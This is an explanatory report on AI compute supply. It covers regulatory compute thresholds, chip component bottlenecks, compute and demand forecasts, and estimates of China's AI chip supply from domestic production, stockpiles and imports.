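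The article's main example is o1, an OpenAI model that was probably GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning. That training probably took less than 10% as much computation as GPT-4o's pre-training, yet the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose from 48% to 77%. The EU and California count the computation used in reinforcement learning, but give each operation the same weight as one in pre-training.

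Some of o1's improvement came from letting the model reason for longer before answering. That computation happens after training, so training totals don't include it. Tools such as web search and coding software can also make a finished model more capable without adding to its training total.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, reply that a threshold should only be a first filter. It picks out models that deserve a closer look, and tests of those models then inform what safeguards they need. Developers can estimate a model's training compute while planning the run, before there is a model to test. The European Commission relies on this, asking developers to make an estimate before pre-training starts and to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues think developers typically know this one to three weeks before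 pre-training begins.

Epoch AI accepts these advantages and expects the largest spenders to keep producing the most capable models. The reply is therefore strongest for large new runs and weaker when a developer improves an existing model with a little extra training, which may use too little computation to give any warning. Erben and colleagues say that thresholds would stop working as a preventive tool if this became the main route to better models, although they saw no sign of it in 2025. *California SB 53* (2025) likewise recognises that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

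Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models, but also many that pose little risk. Erben and colleagues already considered 1e25 FLOP too low and recommended that the EU raise it to 1e26. At that level, the invented model would be exempt under every rule for what to count, even one that included its experiments and the training of the larger model.

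## What limits new supply, and models that project it

The computing power available for future models depends on how many AI chips manufacturers can add to the existing stock. Each chip needs parts from several production lines, so the scarcest part limits how many chips manufacturers can finish.

### Output as the smallest of several supplies

TSMC makes the logic dies on round slices of silicon called wafers. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC then joins the dies and memory using a packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which sets them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between the dies and memory. The finished chip also needs space in a data centre with enough electricity and cooling.

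For a single chip design, two formulas describe this chain:

**Chips finished = min(dies ÷ dies per chip, packages, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)**

**Chips running = min(chips finished, available power ÷ power per chip)**

Suppose an invented chip contains two dies and eight stacks of HBM and needs 2,000 watts of data-centre power. In one quarter, its maker and customers can get these supplies:

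| Input | Supply | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 100,000 wafers with 28 good dies each | 1.4 million chips |
| Packaging | 1.2 million packages | 1.2 million chips |
| HBM | 8 million stacks | 1.0 million chips |
| Powered space | 2.2 gigawatts | 1.1 million chips |

If a chipmaker has only enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to finish 1.0 million chips, extra wafers would not raise its output. With 20% more HBM it could finish 1.2 million, but 100,000 of those would have to wait for data center space with power. If a new design used twelve HBM stacks per chip instead of eight, the original memory supply would be enough for only 667,000 chips. This is why Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* warns that chip counts alone don't show which input limits production.

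The rule holds strictly only for a fixed design over a short period. Over longer periods, designers can use less of a scarce part, and chipmakers can outbid other industries for it.

### Which input has been scarce

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* compares supply and demand for the three components. The dataset covers chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It starts from estimated chip sales, adjusts them for inventory and manufacturing delays, and multiplies the number of chips by the amount of each component per chip, with an allowance for defects. It then divides the result by estimated world supply.

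Packaging was the tightest input in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC expanded during 2025, and their share fell to roughly 80–85%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Memory then became the tightest input, with the four designers using nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025 as they moved to chips with much more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB, compared with 141 GB on the H200.

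The uncertainty ranges also suggest that memory was a tighter limit than packaging. In about 5% of Epoch AI's simulations for 2025, the four designers used more HBM than the world produced. That is impossible, but it implies that median estimates of HBM demand must have been close to total supply. Almost none of the simulations exceeded the supply of packaging.

Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. The widest range for the later figure is 54–73%. Total component spending rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase. The rising cost share is weak evidence of a shortage, because memory's share would also rise if designers put more of it on each chip.

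In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that all three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had effectively sold out and that the shortage would probably continue through 2027. Major customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the lithography machines. Buyers can afford to pay more for memory because components cost only about a quarter of what they paid for AI chips in 2025. A 20% rise in the price of HBM would add about 3% to the price of a chip if the chipmaker passed on just the extra cost.

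Logic wafers limited supply less in 2024 and 2025. The four designers used only about 11% of advanced wafer capacity, and most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. AI chip designers could get more capacity by outbidding those customers, without waiting for a new factory. But Nvidia's Rubin generation moves to TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process, and Epoch AI expects wafers to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

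Power limits where finished chips can run. Tunguz, an investor and blogger, quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying in October 2025 that the company might have chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in. Rising rental prices in 2026 show that operational chips were scarce, but not whether the shortage was of chips or of buildings with power.

Memory is the most likely limit on world production in late 2026, while power also limits some chip owners. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* still described demand as exceeding supply. A shortage restricts total supply more than any one buyer, and shipments of Google's TPUs still rose sharply in the third quarter of 2026.

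### How long expansion takes

The lengths of recent shortages give a rough idea of lead times. The packaging shortage lasted less than a year before TSMC's expansion eased it. The memory shortage began in 2025 and will have lasted about three years if it continues through 2027.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives growth rates for each component. Dean wrote it for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025.

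| Input | Growth in capacity | Time to ease a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers | About 15% a year | Short if AI firms outbid others, years if TSMC must build factories |
| CoWoS packaging | 2.5× from 2023 to 2024, then a planned 1.6× a year to 2026 | Less than a year in 2024–2025 |
| HBM | 2.5× from 2023 to 2024, after which SK Hynix projected 1.6× growth in demand | Probably about three years from 2025 |
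| Powered space | Dean's forecast requires about 2× a year | Depends on the local grid |

Installing data-centre equipment is quick once a building has power. CoreWeave's installation times of three months or less don't include constructing the building or connecting it to the grid, which take much longer.

Long lead times make shortages more likely because suppliers have to guess demand before they build. According to Dean, TSMC expected demand for AI chips to grow by 50% a year. A supplier that plans for that growth two years ahead expands to 2.25 times its current capacity. If demand for its part grows by 65% a year, customers will want 2.72 times as much, and the supplier will fall 17% short. A supplier that guesses too high ends up with expensive idle factories, so it has a reason to be cautious.

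### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

Dean's forecast applies the minimum rule to growth rates. He expected packaging and HBM capacity to double each year, and did not expect wafers to be a limit before 2028. He divided the growth factor of 2 by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make, so he forecast that the number of chips, measured by silicon area, would grow by a factor of about 1.65 a year.

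Based on past trends, he also expected each unit of area to become 1.35 times as powerful each year. He checked this against Nvidia's plans. He projected that a Rubin chip would have six times the H100's speed and 2.4 times its die area, or 2.5 times the speed per unit of area. Over three years, that is a factor of 1.36 a year.

**Growth in computing power = 1.65 × 1.35 = about 2.2 times a year**

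Dean rounds this to 2.25 and projects that the world's stock will grow from about 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. He assumes chips remain usable for about four years.

The sales data now cover much of the forecast period:

| End of year | Dean's stock (H100e) | Total sold, from Epoch AI's data (H100e) | Dean compared with sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million | just under 7 million | about 23% higher |
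| 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million | 10% lower |
| 2026 | 40 million | about 53 million if sales keep growing 2.5× a year | 25% lower |

Dean's starting figure was too high and his projected growth too slow. In his table the stock roughly doubles in 2025, while the total sold almost tripled. The sales figures also include chips not yet running, so the gap in usable chips at the end of 2026 may be smaller than 25%. If 42 million H100e are running by then, Dean's figure will be 5% too low.

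His figures for wafers look sound. He estimated that AI chips would need as much wafer area as 9 million H100-sized dies in 2025, and that TSMC's advanced lines could make about 70 million such dies in 2023. If capacity grew 15% a year, AI chips would use just under 10% of it in 2025, close to Epoch AI's figure of 11%.

#### Shares of the leading developers

Dean also forecast what share of the world's stock the leading developers would use, and expected the leader's share to rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. The leader's share would grow 1.5 times a year. Multiplied by the growth of the world's stock, this means the leader's compute would grow 3.4 times a year.

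The forecast has been close for OpenAI so far. It gives the leading company 9% of 18 million H100e around the end of 2025, or 1.62 million, and Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had 1.74 million. The forecast for xAI was much too high. Dean expected xAI to add 1.3 million H100e in 2025 to the 200,000 it already had, but Epoch AI estimates that it had about 615,000 at the end of the year.

The forecast for the largest training run was also much higher than anything publicly known. Dean projected a run of 4e27 FLOP between July 2025 and February 2026. His inputs reproduce it:

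1. The leading company's share: 18 million H100e × 9% = 1.62 million.
2. The part used for training: 1.62 million × 40% = 648,000.
3. Computation over eight months (21 million seconds) at 30% of peak 16-bit speed: 648,000 × 9.895e14 × 0.3 × 21 million = 4.0e27 FLOP.

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, Grok 4's, used about 5e26 FLOP, an eighth of the projected amount. The difference may come mostly from the second step. By the earlier figures for OpenAI, final training runs take about 5% of a developer's compute. Using 5% instead of 40% would lower the projected run to 5e26 FLOP.

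Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* extends the projection to 2031 and divides the stock among world regions. It relies heavily on Dean's forecast, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence.

### GATE: investment as part of the model

Dean takes growth rates from the supply chain. The Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), an economic model that Epoch AI released in 2025, instead works out how much investment would be worthwhile. "Endogenous" means that the model calculates investment rather than taking it as given.

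Its account of compute resembles the account of chips, with money as the source of new supply. In simplified form:

**Next year's compute = this year's compute − losses + investment ÷ price of compute**

**Compute = training compute + inference compute**

Suppose the stock is 40 million H100e, 2 million wear out, and companies invest $600 billion at $20,000 per H100e. That investment adds 30 million, so the next year's stock is 68 million. Using more of the stock for training lets AI do more kinds of work later, while using more for inference gets more work done now with existing AI. That work raises economic output, and part of the extra output pays for more compute.

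GATE makes investment more expensive when it rises quickly, which is a rough substitute for the cost of expanding factories quickly. It has no separate limits for HBM or packaging.

GATE's results depend heavily on assumptions about how much work AI can eventually do and how valuable that work is, so the model is more useful for comparing scenarios than for predicting next year's chip sales. If actual investment is lower than the model's, sales data can't show whether investors expect less from AI than the model assumes or are unable to buy what they want.

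### Is demand for tokens outrunning capacity?

Sevilla's essay on a possible compute crunch begins by estimating how many tokens the world's Blackwell chips could produce for users if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model with a trillion parameters. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of these chips by the end of 2025, which provided roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

To answer a request, a chip first processes the whole prompt and then produces the answer one token at a time. It has to reread the model's parameters from memory for each new token, but it can share that reading among many users. Since chips can calculate and move data at the same time, the slower activity determines the total time:

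**Time per batch = max(time to calculate, time to move data)**

For requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, a rack of 72 chips needs about 1.5 milliseconds of calculation per user. Moving the data takes about 869 milliseconds plus 0.5 milliseconds per user. Most of the 869 milliseconds is spent reading 500 GB of parameters 1,000 times at 576 TB per second.

| Users served together | Calculation | Data movement | Output tokens per second |
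|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 ms | 919 ms | 109,000 |
| 869 | 1,304 ms | 1,304 ms | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 ms | 1,869 ms | 667,000 |

Beyond 869 users, a larger batch adds no output because the chips have no spare calculating capacity. The essay compares a fuller version of this model with 111 real tests. In the best fit, chips reach 65% of their peak calculating speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, which lowers the rack's output to about 400,000 tokens per second.

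Across all the Blackwell chips, that gives 20 billion output tokens per second for these short requests. The total falls to 6 billion for requests with 25,000 input tokens, and to 500 million for requests with 128,000 input tokens, which can occur when AI agents write software. Sevilla expects this capacity to grow by a factor of 3.4 each year.

#### Estimating demand

No one publishes total demand for tokens, so the essay uses several proxies. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second, probably counting both input and output. Exponential View, a research newsletter, estimated about 5 billion per second for all providers. Both totals had been growing about tenfold a year.

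Software engineers are another proxy. There are about 30 million worldwide, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day. If that share of all engineers used as many tokens per person as staff at Meta or Apple, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

If demand and capacity keep growing at the essay's rates, the time before demand overtakes capacity is:

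**Years = ln(capacity ÷ demand) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4)**

| Length of input | Capacity per second | If demand is 200 million | If demand is 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 0.4 years |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 0.8 years | Already overtaken |

So the estimate is consistent with anything from an existing shortage to one several years away. The case for a near-term shortage is much stronger when requests are long. The table also treats Blackwell chips as the entire supply and assumes they run only inference. Other chips also serve users, and developers use many Blackwells for research.

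The tenfold growth is hard to interpret because it is growth in tokens served, which can't exceed what providers' chips could produce. If capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4 times, the other factor of 2.9 must have come from smaller models, better software, shorter requests, or chips that had been idle or doing other work. Sevilla suggests that smaller and more efficient models enabled much of the growth.

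Token counts can also understate demand for computation. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power, points out in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that larger models require more computation for inference. If users move from a small model to a large one, chips may do far more computation for the same number of tokens.

#### The record since May 2026

Companies' behaviour in 2026 was consistent with a compute shortage. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) reports that OpenAI had scaled back its video tool Sora to free compute for its main services. Anthropic reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours. Poor planning by individual companies could also explain such measures, but the rise in rental prices suggests that spare capacity was scarce across the market.

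The essay's growth rate for supply, 3.4 times a year, is harder to check. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. But capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks, had grown 4.6 times on an index that also covers memory and communication between chips. If supply grew 4.6 times a year, the 1.5 years in the table would become 2.1.

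### The argument from a limited share

How soon chip production limits the leading developers depends on how quickly their share of the world's compute grows. Epoch AI's May 2026 essay on frontier developers works this out for OpenAI and Anthropic, which together used 15–20% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grows f times a year and the world's grows w times, then:

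**Share after t years = starting share × (f ÷ w)^t**

If the two companies start out using 20% of the world's compute, with f = 4 and w = 3, their share would double in about two and a half years and exceed 80% after five. They could not keep growing at that rate for a sixth year.

The limit on new chips arrives sooner than the limit on the stock. To keep growing, the two companies need this share of each year's additions:

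**Share of new chips = share at start of year × (f − 1) ÷ (w − 1)**

The results depend strongly on the world's growth rate. The table compares the essay's factor of 3 with 2.5, the more recent growth rate of sales:

| Year | World grows 3×: share at year's end | Share of that year's new chips | World grows 2.5×: share at year's end | Share of that year's new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 30% | 32% | 40% |
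| 2 | 36% | 40% | 51% | 64% |
| 3 | 47% | 53% | 82% | 102% |
| 4 | 63% | 71% | impossible | impossible |
| 5 | 84% | 95% | impossible | impossible |

At the slower world rate, the companies would need more than all the new chips in the third year. They would have to take over older chips from other users, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1. If their own growth slowed to 3x a year, they would have only 35% of the world's compute after three years.

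Forecasts for 2026 suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's AI compute is rising quickly. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that each company will have 5–6 GW by the end of the year, which implies that their compute will roughly quadruple again, from a total of 2.9 million H100e to about 11.7 million. If about 42 million H100e are running worldwide by then, their share will have risen from 18% to 28%, and they will have taken about a third of the year's additions.

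The practical ceiling on the leaders' share of the world's AI compute is probably well below 100%. Google and Meta own about a third of that compute and need much of it for their own models, search and advertising. Other companies have reserved capacity under long contracts. Once the leaders reach the ceiling, their compute growth slows to the rate at which the world's total grows.

#### Efficiency gains

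A company with a fixed share can still do more with each chip. Inference capacity recently grew 4.6 times while raw computing power grew 2.6 times, so each unit of computing power supported about 1.8 times as much inference. If that continued, a company whose compute grew 2.5 times a year could increase its inference output about 4.4 times a year.

That weakens the conclusion that reaching the ceiling would sharply slow the use of AI. It is less reassuring for training, because the index measures inference and part of the gain may come from a single switch to chips with more memory. Competitors can also buy those chips, so the gains don't by themselves give the leaders a larger share.

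#### Higher prices

Leading developers can draw capacity away from less profitable uses by paying more. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which gives it more money to bid for capacity. Higher prices also encourage memory makers to expand and let AI chip designers take wafers from phone makers.

But higher prices mean each buyer gets less compute for its money. In testimony, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put its compute spending for 2026 at $50 billion, about triple the 2025 figure. If prices were 30% higher on all of that spending, OpenAI would get only 2.3 times as much compute as in 2025. Long contracts at older prices would reduce the effect.

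#### New factories and the money to fill them

New factories would raise the ceiling by making the world's stock grow faster, but easing a shortage of one component may only make another the limit. Dean expects wafers to replace packaging and memory as the constraint after 2027, and growth in chip production to slow from 1.65 to about 1.25 times a year. If computing power per unit of chip area still grew 1.35 times a year, new computing power would grow only about 1.7 times a year.

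AI companies could postpone that limit by taking more wafers from other industries. If they started with 12% of advanced wafers and doubled their use each year while total capacity grew by 15% a year, they would need half of all advanced wafers after about two and a half years and all of them after less than four.

New supply also depends on financing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects hyperscalers' capital spending at $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI's record is short but good so far. It projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and the companies spent $156.1 billion. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, by June the companies' capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors to keep expanding.

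The world's compute could grow fourfold every year only if spending rose much faster than it has. Epoch AI estimates that chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so annual spending would need to grow by a factor of about 3.1 (4 ÷ 1.3). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $3.1 trillion in 2028 and $9.5 trillion in 2029, close to a tenth of today's world output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

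The stock would keep growing even if growth in spending slowed. On Dean's figures, makers add 60 million H100e in 2027 and the stock reaches 100 million. If spending then stayed flat and chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, makers would add 78 million in 2028 and about 101 million in 2029. Before retirements, the stock would grow by 78% in 2028 and 57% in 2029.

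## China's supply: stockpiled parts, domestic chips, imports and rented capacity

US export controls keep Chinese companies from buying most of the world's new AI chips, so they get their compute in other ways. Chinese firms design their own chips and have built many of them with foreign parts. They also import the Nvidia chips that US rules allow, buy smuggled ones, and rent capacity in data centres abroad. The account is:

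**Compute available to Chinese firms = domestic chips + legal imports + smuggled chips − losses + capacity rented abroad**

Stockpiled parts count towards supply only when a company builds them into a chip, so they are not counted separately. Rented chips count towards what Chinese firms use but not towards what they own.

### Dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung

Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two logic dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls. It puts China's stockpile of foreign HBM at about 13 million stacks, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million. Samsung shipped 7 million of those in December 2024, after the US announced controls on HBM but before companies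 had to comply.

Each stockpile was enough for roughly 1.5 million chips:

- 2.9 million dies ÷ 2 per chip = 1.45 million chips
- 13 million HBM stacks ÷ 8 per chip = 1.63 million chips

By this count, the dies would run out slightly before the memory, but China could replace the dies much more easily. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 of the older 910B, which has one die and four stacks of HBM. Those dies alone would need about 10 million stacks, and China made very little HBM.

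In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would run out by the end of the year. They expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and fewer than 1 million in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM.

The memory lasted somewhat longer than that. A 2026 study of Huawei by Epoch AI estimates how much was left at the start of the year:

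1. Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. In late 2024 and 2025 it finished about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, which contain 6.1 million stacks.
3. About 80% of assembled chips worked, so Huawei used up 7.6 million stacks to make them.
4. The remaining 2.8 million stacks were enough for 280,000 working 910Cs.

The assumed yield, the share of assembled chips that work, greatly affects how many chips the leftover stacks would make. They would make 150,000 at a yield of 70% and 410,000 at 90%.

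### What Huawei built in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025. It worked out the total by asking which memory each chip could use:

| Chip | Memory | Chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
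| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The 910C figure is higher than 280,000 because Epoch AI assumes that HBM smuggled into China in 2025 left part of the stockpile available for 2026. It calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. Its own total for the four rows is 880,000 H100e.

Patel and colleagues correctly predicted that HBM would be scarce, and their forecast that Chinese HBM would supply 250,000–300,000 chips was close. They were wrong about the total mainly because Huawei made half of its chips without HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but judged it unsuitable for leading models. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a chip processes the user's prompt, which needs less memory bandwidth than writing the answer.

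The 950PR and 950DT contain the same logic dies, so they count equally in H100e. But the 950PR's memory bandwidth is only 1.6 TB/s, versus 4 TB/s for the 950DT. The H100e total therefore doesn't reflect how much memory bandwidth Huawei gave up to keep production growing.

Huawei's output rises by 88% in chips but only by about two-thirds in computing power, from 530,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in 2025, because a 950 equals about 0.5 H100e, while a 910C equals about 0.77.

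The 1.5 million figure is still a projection. It matches what Huawei reportedly expected to ship, but it includes a production target of 750,000 950PRs. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported that target in spring 2026, when full-scale shipments were still months away. The article also cited an estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a new wafer into finished Ascend chips. At that pace, wafers started after April would not become finished chips in 2026.

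Dividing revenue by shipments gives another check. If Huawei earns the $12 billion it expected and ships 1.5 million chips, the average price is $8,000. The same calculation for 2025, with $7.5 billion and 800,000 chips, gives about $9,400. A lower average is plausible because the 950PR uses cheaper memory. But Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT, so either the 950PR is very cheap or one of the totals is wrong.

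Errors can also arise when one analyst cites another. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate of 200,000–300,000 finished Huawei chips for 2025. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000 for 2025 and 250,000–300,000 for 2026, so the Council seems to have used the wrong year. The Council's own central estimate for 2025 was 400,000 chips, about half of what SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI estimate.

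### How much HBM China can make

Most of China's HBM comes from CXMT, its largest memory maker. Estimates for 2026 differ by a factor of three and a half. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) expected about 7 million from all Chinese makers, enough for roughly 600,000 chips:

7 million stacks × 70% yield ÷ 8 stacks per chip = 612,500 chips

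At the same yield, 2 million stacks would make 175,000 chips. Patel and colleagues' figure of 250,000–300,000 is higher because it leaves out assembly losses.

AI Frontiers calls its 7 million units "dies", but its calculation only works if they are stacks, which each contain several memory dies, often eight. Seven million dies in stacks of eight would make fewer than 80,000 chips.

Epoch AI's estimate is closer to the lower one. Each 950DT has four stacks of Chinese HBM, so 240,000 of them contain about 1 million stacks. Other Chinese chip designers get about a quarter of CXMT's output, so the national total is somewhat higher.

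Timing may explain much of the disagreement. Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis estimate that CXMT will increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. It assumes that CXMT reaches the 30,000 rate in December and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut its 2026 estimate by three quarters. An analyst who applied the December rate to the whole year would get almost 1 million 950DTs.

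### Huawei's roadmap to 2031

Huawei has published plans for several more generations of Ascend chips. Epoch AI compares these plans with Nvidia's and with the likely supply of Chinese memory.

| Year | Chip | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Ascend 950 | About half the H100's 8-bit speed |
| 2027 | Ascend 960 | Twice the 950's performance |
| 2028 | Ascend 970 | Twice the 960's performance |
| 2029 | Ascend 980 | No specifications yet |
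| 2030 | Ascend 990 | First Ascend with logic dies stacked on top of each other |
| 2031 | Not named | Transistor density equivalent to a 1.4-nanometre process |

The 970 would come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which came out four years earlier. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, and its next process will fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. To make the 970 four times as fast as the 950, Huawei must rely mostly on larger dies or more dies per chip. If nothing else improved, each 970 would need about 3.3 times as much silicon as a 950 (4 ÷ 1.2).

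Larger dies are also more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly over the wafer:

**Yield of large die = (yield of small die)^(large area ÷ small area)**

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Stacking two dies lowers the yield further because both have to work. About half of the stacks of two phone dies would work, compared with 1% to 2% of stacks of two large dies. Huawei plans to use stacking in phone chips for several years before it tries it on an Ascend.

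The same formula suggests why Huawei shrank its logic dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to 400 in the 950. At the phone chip's defect rate, the yield would rise from 18% to 35%. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so SMIC would get about 3.3 times as many good dies per wafer.

#### Output from Chinese HBM alone

Epoch AI also projects how many chips Huawei could make if it used only Chinese HBM. The projection assumes that:

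- CXMT uses 55,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028
- Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028
- the smaller maker XMC produces a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei
- HBM remains the limit on production, rather than wafers or packaging.

On these assumptions, Huawei's output rises from about 120,000 H100e in 2026 to just under 1 million in 2028. Nvidia's rises from 23 million to nearly 100 million. Epoch AI divides the gap between them into two factors:

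**Nvidia's output ÷ Huawei's = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of computing power per gigabyte of HBM**

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Ratio of computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 | 9 |
| Nvidia's output ÷ Huawei's | About 200 | About 100 |

More Chinese memory narrows the gap, but Nvidia's faster chips widen it again. The gap in total memory bandwidth is smaller, about 71-fold in 2026 and 32-fold in 2028.

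The projection excludes the 950PR, so it estimates how much production Chinese HBM can support, not how much Huawei will make. Including the 950PR brings Huawei's 2026 output of chips with probably Chinese memory to about 500,000 H100e and reduces the gap with Nvidia from about 200 times to 46 times. Nothing in Huawei's published specifications indicates that later chips will use slower memory, but a continuing HBM shortage could lead Huawei to use it.

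Epoch AI offers only a rough scenario for 2030, in which Huawei makes 12–18 million H100e. Epoch assumed that Chinese factories would process 2 million memory wafers a month, more than the 1.4 million in some estimates, and had to guess the specifications of the Ascend 980.

### Other Chinese chipmakers

Huawei accounts for about half of China's domestic AI chips but most of their computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts about 1.25 million Huawei chips, most of them sold by the end of 2025, with a capacity of 701,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Nine other companies sold about 1.2 million chips with a combined capacity of only 204,000 H100e. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, sold 470,000 of them, followed by Baidu's Kunlunxin with 200,000.

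The domestic total is about 904,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. "Domestic" here means designed by Chinese companies. Many of Huawei's chips still contain TSMC dies and Korean memory. Peak speed may also overstate these chips' performance. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, researchers at the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek found that the 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, compared with 77% based on its specifications.

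### Legal imports before the H200

Nvidia sold its weaker, export-compliant chips only in China, so analysts can estimate their number fairly well from its Chinese revenue. ChinaTalk, which relies on Epoch AI's data, gives these figures for the main models:

| Chip | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| A100, before October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
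| H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

Including AMD's chips, legal imports total about 460,000 H100e (range 395,000 to 570,000). The A100 figure is the least certain because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide.

China bought 13 times as many H20s as H800s but got less than twice as much computing power from them. That comparison understates the H20's value for inference. ChinaTalk notes that the H20 has high memory bandwidth and may be better than an H100 at serving users.

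### The H200s in Hong Kong

The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so each one counts as one H100e. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, but Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had not shipped any by spring 2026. US regulators required Chinese buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing had told its companies to use Nvidia hardware mainly abroad.

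Some H200s arrived later in the year. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from 5 November 2026, cites a source saying that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. But about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet allowed them into mainland China.

Chinese companies want these chips, which already exist but are not being used. Together they have more computing capacity than all the chips China had legally imported by the end of 2025. The 5e26 FLOP training run in the earlier example needed 14.6 million chip-days, so 600,000 H200s could complete it in about 24 days.

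Analysts could easily misclassify the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. A count of Nvidia's deliveries might include them in China's stock, because Hong Kong is part of China, while a count of mainland data centres would leave them out. If Beijing approved the imports, the data-centre count would rise by 600,000 even though nobody had made or sold any more chips.

Nvidia's accounts do not show where the whole stockpile came from. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At the 2025 prices of $22,000–30,000 per chip, that would buy 80,000 to 109,000 chips, while a stock of 600,000 would cost $13–18 billion. Nvidia may have booked some of the sales in another quarter or under another location, or it may still own some of the chips. The 600,000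 figure also comes from two unnamed sources.

Prices on the mainland show how scarce the chips were. According to CNA, by the end of October sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

The stockpile is unlikely to grow soon. Nvidia said on 17 November that it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China (*Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, The Straits Times). It did not give a reason. Chinese companies have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with US rules. These orders do not count as supply yet.

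### Capacity rented abroad

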